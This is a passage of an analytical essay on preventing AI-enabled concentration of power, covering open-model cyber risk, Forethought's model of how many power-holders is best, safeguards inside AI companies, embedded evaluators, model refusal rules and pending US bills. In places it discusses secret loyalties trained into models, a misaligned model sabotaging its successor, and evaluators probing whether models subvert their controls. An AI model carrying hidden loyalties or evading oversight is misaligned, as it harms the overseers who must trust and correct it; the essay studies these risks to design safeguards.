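This concedes a narrow kind of central power and also relies on cryptography. Ishtiaque (2026) reports in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* that Buterin himself warned in October that advances in AI could weaken the cryptographic systems that protect communications and digital assets.

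Scott Alexander argued against SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the idea that employees who think their AI company is reckless should leave and tell the world why. He wanted to preserve a "plan C", in which good companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, use the lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. In November, Buterin (2026) replied in *Contra Scott on SURA*, with "medium confidence", that this plan is functionally the same as an openly domineering plan to win the race. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* lists his alternatives as open model access, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight. Plan C works only if the leading company stays good while nobody can challenge it. Buterin's approach avoids that risk but needs the defences to be ready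 in time.

### Whether every defence has to hold

Seth Herd, who thinks control by one person may be the least bad option, expects defensive technology to work for a while and then fail. Once AI can design new weapons, people will need to develop defences against every kind of weapon in advance. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* mentions viruses tailored to individuals, tiny assassin drones and asteroid strikes. If defence had a 90% chance of winning in each of ten independent fields, it would have only a 35% chance of winning in all ten. Strong AI can also build stronger AI, so Herd compares it to "a gun that can turn into a nuke". Past balances of power don't reassure him, because no earlier kind of power could create new kinds so quickly.

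His opponent, cousin_it, answers that threatening the whole world keeps getting harder because everyone else's technology improves too. One person's AI can find a cure for a virus that somebody else designed in a basement, and police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone. He thinks the likeliest weapons for a small group are ones that copy themselves, such as germs and computer worms, and that defences against these are improving too. He accepts that someone in a basement might invent a machine they could use to hold the world to ransom, but he considers the danger from unaccountable rulers much more certain.

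Some of cousin_it's examples only weakly support wide access, since the police own the drones in one and the National Security Agency's AI stops a cyberattack in another. Herd observes that whoever has AI strong enough to stop every attack could also use it to overpower everyone else. He allows that some power may still be better than none, just as armed civilians can't beat an army but can make oppression harder. He doubts this would help much against a ruler who no longer needs anybody's loyalty.

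Herd's position has a similar difficulty. He thinks safe access for everyone would require increasingly detailed surveillance as factories and computers get smaller, and whoever ran the surveillance would have the concentrated power that sharing access was supposed to prevent. The most hopeful possibility he mentions is to share the surveillance too. Encryption and publicly verifiable AI systems might make it possible to check for security threats while keeping everything else private.

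Herd's earlier essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argued that whoever attacks first is likely to win. One reader thought biotechnology came closest to fitting this claim but doubted that most other fields favour offence so strongly. Another pointed out that if striking first works so well, the first developer should be able to stop everyone else from building such AI, which Herd had expected to be difficult. Herd agreed that the two claims conflict if read strictly, but said that a successful first strike could still be difficult, bloody and dangerous.

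The two writers are much closer on current AI. Herd would like to share power widely until a model could threaten humanity's existence, and thinks the next generation of open models might make the world safer. The writers disagree about whether AI will become that dangerous and what to do if it does.

Wide access may also fail to keep power balanced. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin distinguished AI growth that preserves existing ratios of power from growth that widens a lead. If two systems both double in ability every year, one that starts four times as capable as the other keeps that ratio. If more capable systems improve faster, the ratio keeps rising, and an AI that protects its owner this year may be useless against the leader's AI next year.

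### Software flaws in 2026

Computer security has provided an early test. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model. Later that year, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 came out with open weights. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) judges that it crossed the threshold people had feared. More than a month after its release, he had seen little public evidence that much had changed, and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked.

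A rush of critical flaws in widely used software, which people called "Black October", came next, followed by a large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and admitted that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people work with software. He also cited a test by the research group Epoch AI, which used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have needed to get people to visit the site, and Lambert stressed that finding a flaw is only one step in causing harm.

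Defenders may gain more than attackers from wide access. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders are more numerous, have far more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it. Attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models that monitor them, because open models are only a few months behind and anyone can remove their safeguards, so restricting the best closed models would mostly hurt defenders. Antipov (2026), in *У хакеров — ИИ последнего поколения, у защитников — модели попроще*, reports that in August open-source developers asked AI companies for early access to powerful models so that they could protect their software.

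Casey Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, thinks AI is widening the attackers' lead. An attacker's AI can work through tens of thousands of targets while its owner is at lunch, but defenders have to wait for budgets and committees. His example is an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated the other software on it. Both writers could be right about different defenders, since a large software company can fix a flaw much faster than an airport can replace an old machine. Security professionals quoted in Tucker's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026) expect to keep finding and patching holes "forever".

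The record so far is evidence against the most alarming predictions about open models, but it provides much less evidence about biological risks. A developer can send one fix to a billion computers, but nobody can vaccinate a billion people overnight, and an engineered virus spreads by itself. Herd's argument was also about much stronger AI, and only a few months have passed without a disaster.

### Counting the holders

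Even if the danger were under control, the number of power-holders might still affect how good the future is. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses a simple model to estimate the best number. The model assumes that some moral view is correct and that a few people would devote most of their resources to it, but it doesn't require anyone to know in advance who they are. Forethought calls them "bodhisattvas", after the Buddhist term for those who seek enlightenment for everyone's sake. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. Everyone else is easygoing. They want a pleasant life in this galaxy and don't much mind what happens in distant ones.

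The holders then buy and sell the resources of space. Easygoing holders bid up prices nearby, which leaves distant galaxies cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide those between them. The value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share. If a share *p* of people are bodhisattvas and a share *q* are rivals, the expected value with *N* randomly chosen holders is

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*]

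The part in square brackets is the chance that the group includes at least one bodhisattva or rival. The fraction in front is the share that bodhisattvas get on average when it does. Adding holders raises the chance of including a bodhisattva, but it can't raise bodhisattvas' average share above *p*/(*p* + *q*). If rivals were nine times as common as bodhisattvas, the limit would be 0.1 however many people shared power.

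More holders also raise the chance that one of them is a "destroyer", who wants to ruin everything and can do so alone. Destroyers are Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, now with a share of superhuman power. If a fraction *d* of people are destroyers and a single one reduces the value to zero, the part in brackets becomes (1 − *d*)^*N* − (1 − *d* − *p* − *q*)^*N*. The table assumes that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival.

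| Number of holders | Expected value with no destroyers | Expected value if one person in 100,000 is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | almost 0 |

If destroyers are this common, the best number of holders is about 15,000. Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer, and so estimates that adding holders helps up to about 10,000. But it doubts that one person could destroy so much, since the others could demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system, so it gives this danger less weight than the benefits of diversity.

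The share of people who are bodhisattvas is also extremely uncertain. A person needs a strong commitment to doing good (which Forethought puts at 0.1–50% of people), a sound way of reflecting on it (10–50% of those) and the right moral starting point (1–100% of those). Multiplying these figures gives anything from one person in four to one in a million. A dozen holders are plenty if the figure is one in four, but if it is one in a million, the gains continue until there are about a million holders. Averaged over this range, each tenfold increase in holders adds roughly the same benefit until the gains run out.

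### Goods that everyone values a little

If most people had some ambitious private use for distant galaxies, they would want a lot in return for giving them up. Having more holders could still help, because people may also share weaker preferences. Suppose each holder gets one unit of satisfaction from spending a unit of resources on a private project, and *m* units from spending it on something everybody values. If *m* is one in a thousand, nobody will fund the shared good alone. But if *N* people agree to contribute one unit each, each gives up 1 and gains *mN*. This is worthwhile if *N* ≥ 1/*m*, which here means at least 1,000 people. Forethought thinks *m* could plausibly be anywhere between one in a million and one, so the benefits of adding holders could continue up to about a million.

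The agreement has to bind everyone, because each person would do best if only the others paid. Smaller deals can also compete with it. In Forethought's example, ten people from ten countries each value their own nation's glory 80% as much as their favourite private project, and a good they all share 11% as much. They fund the shared good, because each gets 10 × 0.11 = 1.1 from the deal, compared with 1 from funding a private project. Forethought says that with twenty people, two from each country, each pair would fund its nation's glory. But by the same formula, a pair's deal is worth 1.6 to each member and a deal among all twenty is worth 2.2. The pairs would break away only if the larger deal were harder to arrange or enforce, as it often would be in practice.

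### What the estimate is worth

Forethought combines these considerations and estimates that the best number of holders is between 10,000 and a million. Even a million is only about one in 8,000 people alive today, so this part of the argument supports something far short of democracy. The author's best guess is above this range because the model leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power, the illegitimate ways people often get it, and the tendency of those methods to favour bad people. The model also assumes that value keeps rising in proportion to resources. If a good future needs only a modest amount of any one thing, the case for diversity is probably stronger.

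The most important caveat is that the model assumes power-holders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. Members of a group that seizes power together will be much more alike, so 10,000 employees of one AI company might be equivalent to far fewer than 10,000 randomly chosen people. If 10,000 holders belong to 100 equal blocs whose members all have the same values, the expected value falls from 0.43 to 0.01.

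The exact figures are not very reliable because they depend on guesses about how common saints and destroyers are. The model's most reliable result is that adding holders matters a great deal when there are very few to begin with. Forethought concludes that preventing a coup by a small group is especially important compared with preventing more diffuse concentration, such as rising wealth inequality.

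### Whether diverse groups judge better

In the model, people's values are mostly fixed, but power-holders might improve one another's judgement, since equals have less reason to flatter each other. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of holders from one to between ten and a hundred, as long as they talk to each other and don't retreat to flattering friends and AI systems. A larger group might also include someone who develops a rare moral view that the rest would accept once they understood it. Forethought thinks that benefit could continue up to about 10,000 holders.

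Democratic theorists make the broader claim that large and varied groups reach better decisions than small groups of experts. The oldest version is Condorcet's theorem about majority votes, which David Estlund declined to rely on. The theorem requires voters to judge independently, which is rare. Suppose that 11,000 voters divide equally among eleven AI advisers and vote as they are told, and that each adviser is independently right 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 75% of the time, no more often than if only the eleven advisers had voted. If all the voters follow the same adviser, the majority is right 60% of the time.

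In a 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated teams of problem-solvers looking for the highest of many points arranged in a circle. Each solver had a short list of step lengths to try, and stopped when none of them led to a higher point. The next member of the team started from there. Teams chosen at random beat teams of the best individual solvers, because the best ones tended to search in similar ways and got stuck in the same places.

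Hélène Landemore built a defence of democracy on this idea in *Democratic Reason* (2012). She argues that because nobody knows beforehand which outlook a future political problem will require, including everyone or choosing people at random is likely to work better than selecting those who seem cleverest.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem is trivial, because its assumptions nearly guarantee the conclusion. One assumption is that whenever a solver is stuck below the highest point, somebody in the pool can find a higher one. Jason Brennan, who wants to restrict the vote to the competent, has objected that real voters may be nothing like these solvers. The solvers also agree about which points are higher, while people arguing about abortion or the proper use of a galaxy disagree about which outcomes are better. A varied group is therefore probably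 better at finding the ways a safeguard could fail than at settling what the future should be for. The group may not need to be enormous, since a few hundred people with very different backgrounds could supply much of the variety.

### Proceeds and votes without access

Forethought's model supports sharing proceeds, because each holder in it has resources to use or trade. If 10,000 holders voted on what to do with the galaxies, a lone bodhisattva would lose by 9,999 to one. With a share of the resources, the same person could buy distant galaxies that hardly anyone else wanted. The claim that diverse groups judge better supports sharing decisions. Neither argument requires giving everyone an AI that can design weapons.

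Herd hoped in 2024 that the first governments to control superhuman AI would ban further development and share the benefits of their own systems broadly, though not access to the systems themselves. A large and varied public could also direct a few closely guarded systems by vote. Such plans are vulnerable because whoever physically controls the AI may stop sharing the benefits or ignore the vote, and people without powerful AI of their own would have little to bargain with.

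Supervised access might give the public slightly more influence. Most people already use the best models through a company that monitors their use and refuses dangerous requests, so they get much of the benefit without being able to remove the safeguards. The public could also help set those limits. But users who don't hold the model can lose access overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

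## Checks on those who build and command AI

Sharing AI's benefits, or decisions about AI, works only if people can restrain whoever controls it without relying on the controller's goodwill. A safeguard's value therefore depends largely on who can remove it. An audit, for example, does little to restrain a chief executive who can cancel it.

### Security that binds the boss

Most company security aims to keep out thieves and spies, but the senior executives who most worry Forethought may already have permission to use a model without its safeguards or to change how staff train the next one. If they lack that permission, they can demand it. Forethought therefore recommends that nobody be able to do these things alone. Several people would have to approve any use of an unrestricted model, and software would record how it was used. Separate teams would handle different stages of training, and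 more than one person would review each piece of code.

Staff could also take a fingerprint of each model as soon as training ends. This is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and it changes if the weights do. If staff keep copies of it in several places, nobody can secretly alter the model later. A fingerprint doesn't help against a secret loyalty trained into the model beforehand, so code reviewers and auditors would have to catch that.

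Companies already use some of these measures against theft. Anthropic said in 2025 that it required two people to approve access to model weights. Such a rule restrains a chief executive only if the second person can refuse without losing their job. It would not restrain the chief executive if the second approver were an AI that obeys them, so Forethought wants different human teams to control each stage of development even after AI could do all the work.

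A company can drop these rules unless a law or contract requires them, and it will often be tempted to. Researchers often retrain models for ordinary experiments, and any retraining could produce a model that ignores its rules. If every experiment needed two signatures, people would soon sign without reading.

A plot that gets past these controls may still have witnesses. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation for whistleblowers, in case other kinds of openness fail. California's SB 53 already protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks, and a company cannot take that protection away. But whistleblower laws only help if some human knows about the plot, and in a company that has replaced most of its staff with AI, perhaps nobody would. Forethought suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent outsiders if someone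 asks for help with a coup. An executive planning a coup would want to switch off these alerts, so the outsiders would need a way to check that they still worked.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. Companies may use a model internally long before they release it, and a misaligned one could meanwhile sabotage its successor. Much of the risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Apollo, a safety laboratory, stood to benefit from this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator. But the argument is sound, and it applies equally to a human plot, since an executive who wanted a secretly loyal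 model would have to interfere with its training.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The company gave the team's six members equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

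A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with access limited to an agreed task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks of work on OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

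*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publishing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

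Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily, but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as apparently much more restrictive than what Altman offered.

The most important difference between the two companies is how freely evaluators can investigate. METR's staff at Anthropic can follow a lead much as an employee could. An evaluator confined to one training run won't notice something odd in another, and anyone hiding something would presumably keep it out of the run being examined. The companies differ less on publication, because both can remove sensitive material. But OpenAI's rule about conversations with employees is a serious limit, since a worried engineer's account is often the first sign of trouble.

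Outside access has already revealed a difference between an AI company's public and confidential statements. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the confidential version that METR read, the company was less certain and allowed that the true figure might be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Without METR, nobody outside Anthropic would have known about the difference.

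METR can report a problem but cannot make Anthropic fix it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic, which is some evidence of independence, but Gyges is right that Anthropic could revoke its authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't make them leave.

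Only a law could give evaluators that kind of security. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require independent monitors at every company. The SI Force, a White House body, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, but a later administration could drop that demand.

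### What the models will refuse

Forethought also recommends building limits into the AI systems themselves. Developers would train them to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or give an AI a secret loyalty. AI systems in an army or a ministry could then refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers and officials can now.

Some published rules already limit what AI models may do for the people who build and command them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude must never assist the most extreme seizures of control, however good the argument for them seems. In less extreme cases, it should consider whether the people gaining power are using a fair process, can be held to account and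 are acting openly. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. It also ranks OpenAI's basic rules above instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those instructions above users' requests.

A rule that AI must obey the law is too narrow by itself. Building a secret loyalty into a model might not be illegal, and when two officials each claim to be acting lawfully, an AI may not be able to tell who is right. A government's own lawyers can also declare its plans lawful, which is why the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of Claude mattered so much. A ban on helping with illegitimate power covers more of these cases, but it requires the AI to make political judgements that it may get wrong. It is therefore much safer for an AI to refuse to help, and leave people to settle the dispute, than to act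 to stop a leader and become an unchecked power-holder itself.

A plotter can also easily get around refusals by working one step at a time, because much of what they need looks like ordinary lobbying or security research. If a plot takes 40 requests and the AI has a 5% chance of recognising each one as suspicious, it has an 87% chance of noticing at least one. That figure assumes the chances are independent, which makes it too high, because copies of a model tend to miss the same things. If the AI only refuses, the plotter can reword the request and carry on, but if someone else reviews a log of suspicious requests, one may be enough to expose the plot. Forethought recommends such reviews and says reviewers should have information about each user's job, so that they can judge whether a request makes sense.

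The companies write these rules and can rewrite them. Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help with this work, but the company could train the next Claude on a different text from the one he and his colleagues write. The 2026 constitution covers only general-access models, not those Anthropic trains for specialised purposes. The rules therefore restrain customers and junior staff much more than they restrain the company's leaders.

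Publishing the rules for a company's AI models makes it harder to change them unnoticed, as long as the company trains the models to follow the published version. To check this, Forethought wants several independent groups to test how well models comply, and auditors with deep access to look for secret loyalties. A government could also write the rules into its contract with a company, so that neither could change them alone.

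### Governments that buy and command AI

A government that buys all its military AI from one company depends on that company's honesty. Forethought recommends using several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems would not spread to every system and the systems could monitor one another. The Pentagon signed AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, although it later blacklisted Anthropic. Several contracts are not enough if the systems come to depend on one company's technology. A defence ministry can also return to a single supplier whenever that is cheaper, unless the legislature forbids it.

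Using several suppliers restrains the companies but does little to restrain a head of state, since every contract could require the AI to obey the president. Forethought therefore proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. This is only a recommendation so far, and commanders will object that it would slow them down in a war.

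The legislature must oversee the executive, but it usually knows much less about what the executive's AI can do. Forethought recommends briefing legislators from every major party as well as officials, because a committee led by the president's allies may prefer not to ask about the AI's capabilities. It also recommends that the legislature have its own technical experts. Congress can already summon people to testify. In early December 2026, its committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due before a Senate committee on 17 December. But members can't use this power to ask about a model they don't know exists.

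### Three proposals before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. The proposals, none of which is law, would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
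|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |
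| Status | Revised bill | Bill | Discussion draft |

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act, proposed in July, which would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two proposals. This keeps some power with the states, which could still enforce stricter rules if the federal regulator were weak or captured. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill, has not formally backed the revision.

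Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to approving models. A statute would improve on a secret framework if it made officials apply published rules, but it would also make the power to refuse a licence permanent.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists civil penalties, "targeted emergency authority" and due process among its planned provisions. The draft would make developers liable for some unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight,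 which in effect would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors present this as a safety measure, but requiring human oversight would also keep people inside the companies who could notice a plot and refuse to join it.

Private and government testing each have a weakness. If companies pay private verifiers, the verifiers have a reason to please them, as accountants sometimes do. Government evaluators don't depend on the companies, but they answer to superiors in the executive branch.

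Companies are trying to influence the rules they face. In October, *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic may have thought a modest bill was more likely to pass. But one argument for building frontier AI at a safety-minded company was that success would give the company influence in Washington, which it could use to ask for tough rules.

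### When the wrong person controls the regulator

Suppose Congress lets the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models, and two companies finish equally capable ones in the same month. Company A has refused to let the government use its AI to watch protesters, while company B has agreed. The president wants A punished and can dismiss the Secretary. The Secretary blocks A's model as unsafe and lets B release its own. The Secretary has used the power to restrain a company, as Congress intended, but every other company has now seen that refusing the president can get its model blocked.

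Published standards and independent tests would make this harder. If evaluators whom the Secretary can't dismiss have found the two models equally safe, the Secretary has to explain why only one is on sale. Congress could also make every order lapse unless a court confirms it. If the Secretary wrongly blocked 10% of safe models and judges wrongly confirmed 10% of those orders, only 1% of safe models would stay blocked. But court review would also release some dangerous models. If the Secretary blocked 90% of dangerous models and judges confirmed 90% of those orders, 81% of dangerous models would stay blocked.

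That calculation assumes the judges reach their own view. If they see only the evidence the Secretary chooses to send, they will tend to repeat the Secretary's mistakes, so the evaluators should report directly to the court. The court also has to act quickly. Anthropic's models were off the market for nineteen days in June 2026, so even an order that lapsed after thirty days would have lasted long enough to do the same damage.

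Leaders of both parties in Congress should receive the reasons for each order and a list of the models that the government let through. Legislators could then spot a pattern of favouritism even if a company was too worried about its next review to sue.

Congress would also have to limit how the government uses a model it has blocked. If officials could still use the model themselves, blocking it would give them an advantage over their rivals and critics. A fair rule would let the government use the model only for narrow purposes, such as fixing software flaws, and only under the supervision of more than one branch.

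The Secretary might instead approve a dangerous model because its maker is a friend. Court confirmation wouldn't help, because there would be no order to confirm. Stronger state laws might still stop the release, and the maker could be liable for some of the harm under the SAFE AI Act.

The SAFE AI Act would give the Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues. If the safety standards and embedded evaluators are among the slower measures, the Secretary could block models for more than a year without those checks in place. Congress could fix this by requiring quick court review and reports to both parties from the first day.

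### A leader determined to remove them

One objection to these safeguards is that a leader determined to gain power will remove them. A chief executive can dismiss the evaluators, and a president can replace the Secretary or press a friendly majority in Congress to change the law.

Forethought accepts that safeguards could be removed, but doubts that it would be easy. Some can't be removed without another party's consent. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, for instance, and a company that stopped sharing information would annoy other powerful people who relied on it. It is also harder to find an excuse for removing safeguards that impose little burden, which is a good reason to develop security that barely slows researchers down.

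The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic supports only part of this reply. The government could not change Anthropic's terms by itself, and its attempt made the disagreement public. But it could punish the company and sign with OpenAI within a day. Contract terms protect much better if every supplier insists on them or a law requires them.

Forethought argues more persuasively that many people who would seize power given an easy chance would never work for years to create one. An executive who already has sole control of an unrestricted model may be tempted to use it to take power. If the same executive first had to get rid of the evaluators, change the approval rules and recruit several colleagues, they may never seriously plan a coup. Safeguards could therefore prevent a large share of coups even if a sufficiently determined person could defeat them all. They would do much less against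 someone who had planned to take power from the start.

Forethought also hopes that powerful people will support strong safeguards because none of them knows who will be in a position to seize control. A leader who expects to be in that position has less to gain from safeguards, so agreements are easier to reach before anyone is far ahead.

Checks on those who build and command AI may not last. Forethought mentions the 1943 Quebec Agreement as a model for sharing decisions between countries. In it, the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent. After the war, the Americans had the bombs and no longer needed British help to build them. Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation in 1946, and by early 1948 Britain had given up its veto.

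## Giving the public a say and a share

Most checks on AI companies and governments only stop the people in charge from doing certain things. They don't give anyone else a say in what AI should be for or a share of the money it earns. Many proposals would give more people one or the other, but few would give the public a right it could enforce.

### Forty people chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence, argue and make recommendations. The EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss technical university, held one with the University of Geneva in November 2025 and describes it in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

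The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to give up two weekends. The organisers drew 40 of them by a weighted lottery, which gave volunteers from under-represented groups a better chance. This corrected some of the imbalance. Graduates made up 44% of those who answered, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the assembly. But only one in forty of those contacted volunteered, and no weighting can fully correct for the ways they differed from everyone else.

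On the first weekend, members questioned experts and two members of parliament and listed the issues that mattered to them. On the second, they narrowed these to five and voted on the wording of 20 non-binding proposals, including a federal AI office and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

The assembly also shows how organisers might influence a result without meaning to. A professor at the AI centre gave the introductory talk and spoke again the next day. By the end, members viewed AI more favourably than before and asked for lasting public funding for AI research, citing EPFL as an example. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people who hear one account of a subject can't easily tell what another speaker would have added. Perhaps learning about AI makes people like it more, whoever the speakers are. An assembly could test this by letting people who disagree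 about AI each choose some of the speakers.

### Asking people how AI should behave

AI companies have consulted more people, but on narrower questions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans for principles that an AI model should follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe turning the answers into a constitution and training a model on it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that this is a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants chose would govern everyone.

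Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who argues that diverse groups judge better than small expert ones, reviews such experiments in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. In some areas, a model trained on the publicly written principles was less biased than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. But a small internal team wrote the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from Claude and some outside experts but not from the public.

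In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people. Participants wrote down their opinions, and the system drafted a group statement and revised it after they criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Disagreement fell in the groups it mediated but not in groups that talked without a mediator. The system was no better than people at including the minority's view. Because this was research, the statements bound nobody. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* reports that the system took seconds where human mediators took minutes. That speed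 could make discussion among very large numbers of people much cheaper to run.

*Collective alignment* (OpenAI, August 2025) compared OpenAI's Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, and an AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed most on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI's staff then decided which of the resulting proposed changes to the Spec to adopt, defer or reject.

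OpenAI acknowledges that it chose the prompts, required participants to read English, and never asked them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also says that public input is less likely to change a rule the higher that rule ranks in the Spec. This makes it harder for a thousand participants to change important safety rules, but it gives the public the least influence over the rules that matter most for power concentration.

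The Collective Intelligence Project now consults people regularly. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. These results don't bind companies or governments either. The organisation writes in *Democracy and AI*, its review of the year, that oversight of AI exists in principle but "usable leverage remains limited".

### Getting someone to act on the answer

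A company that consults the public without promising to follow the answer gets credit for asking while still making the decision itself. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes a warning that online participation can engage people without giving them influence. Governments also hold consultations that they don't fully follow. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but the government weakened many of them, and in 2021 the convention's members rated its response 3.3 out of 10.

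Ireland has had more success by combining assemblies with referendums. After one assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, two thirds of voters chose to repeal it in 2018. The referendum bound the government, which the assembly had no power to do. Voters can also reject proposals that come out of this process, as the Irish did with two amendments in 2024.

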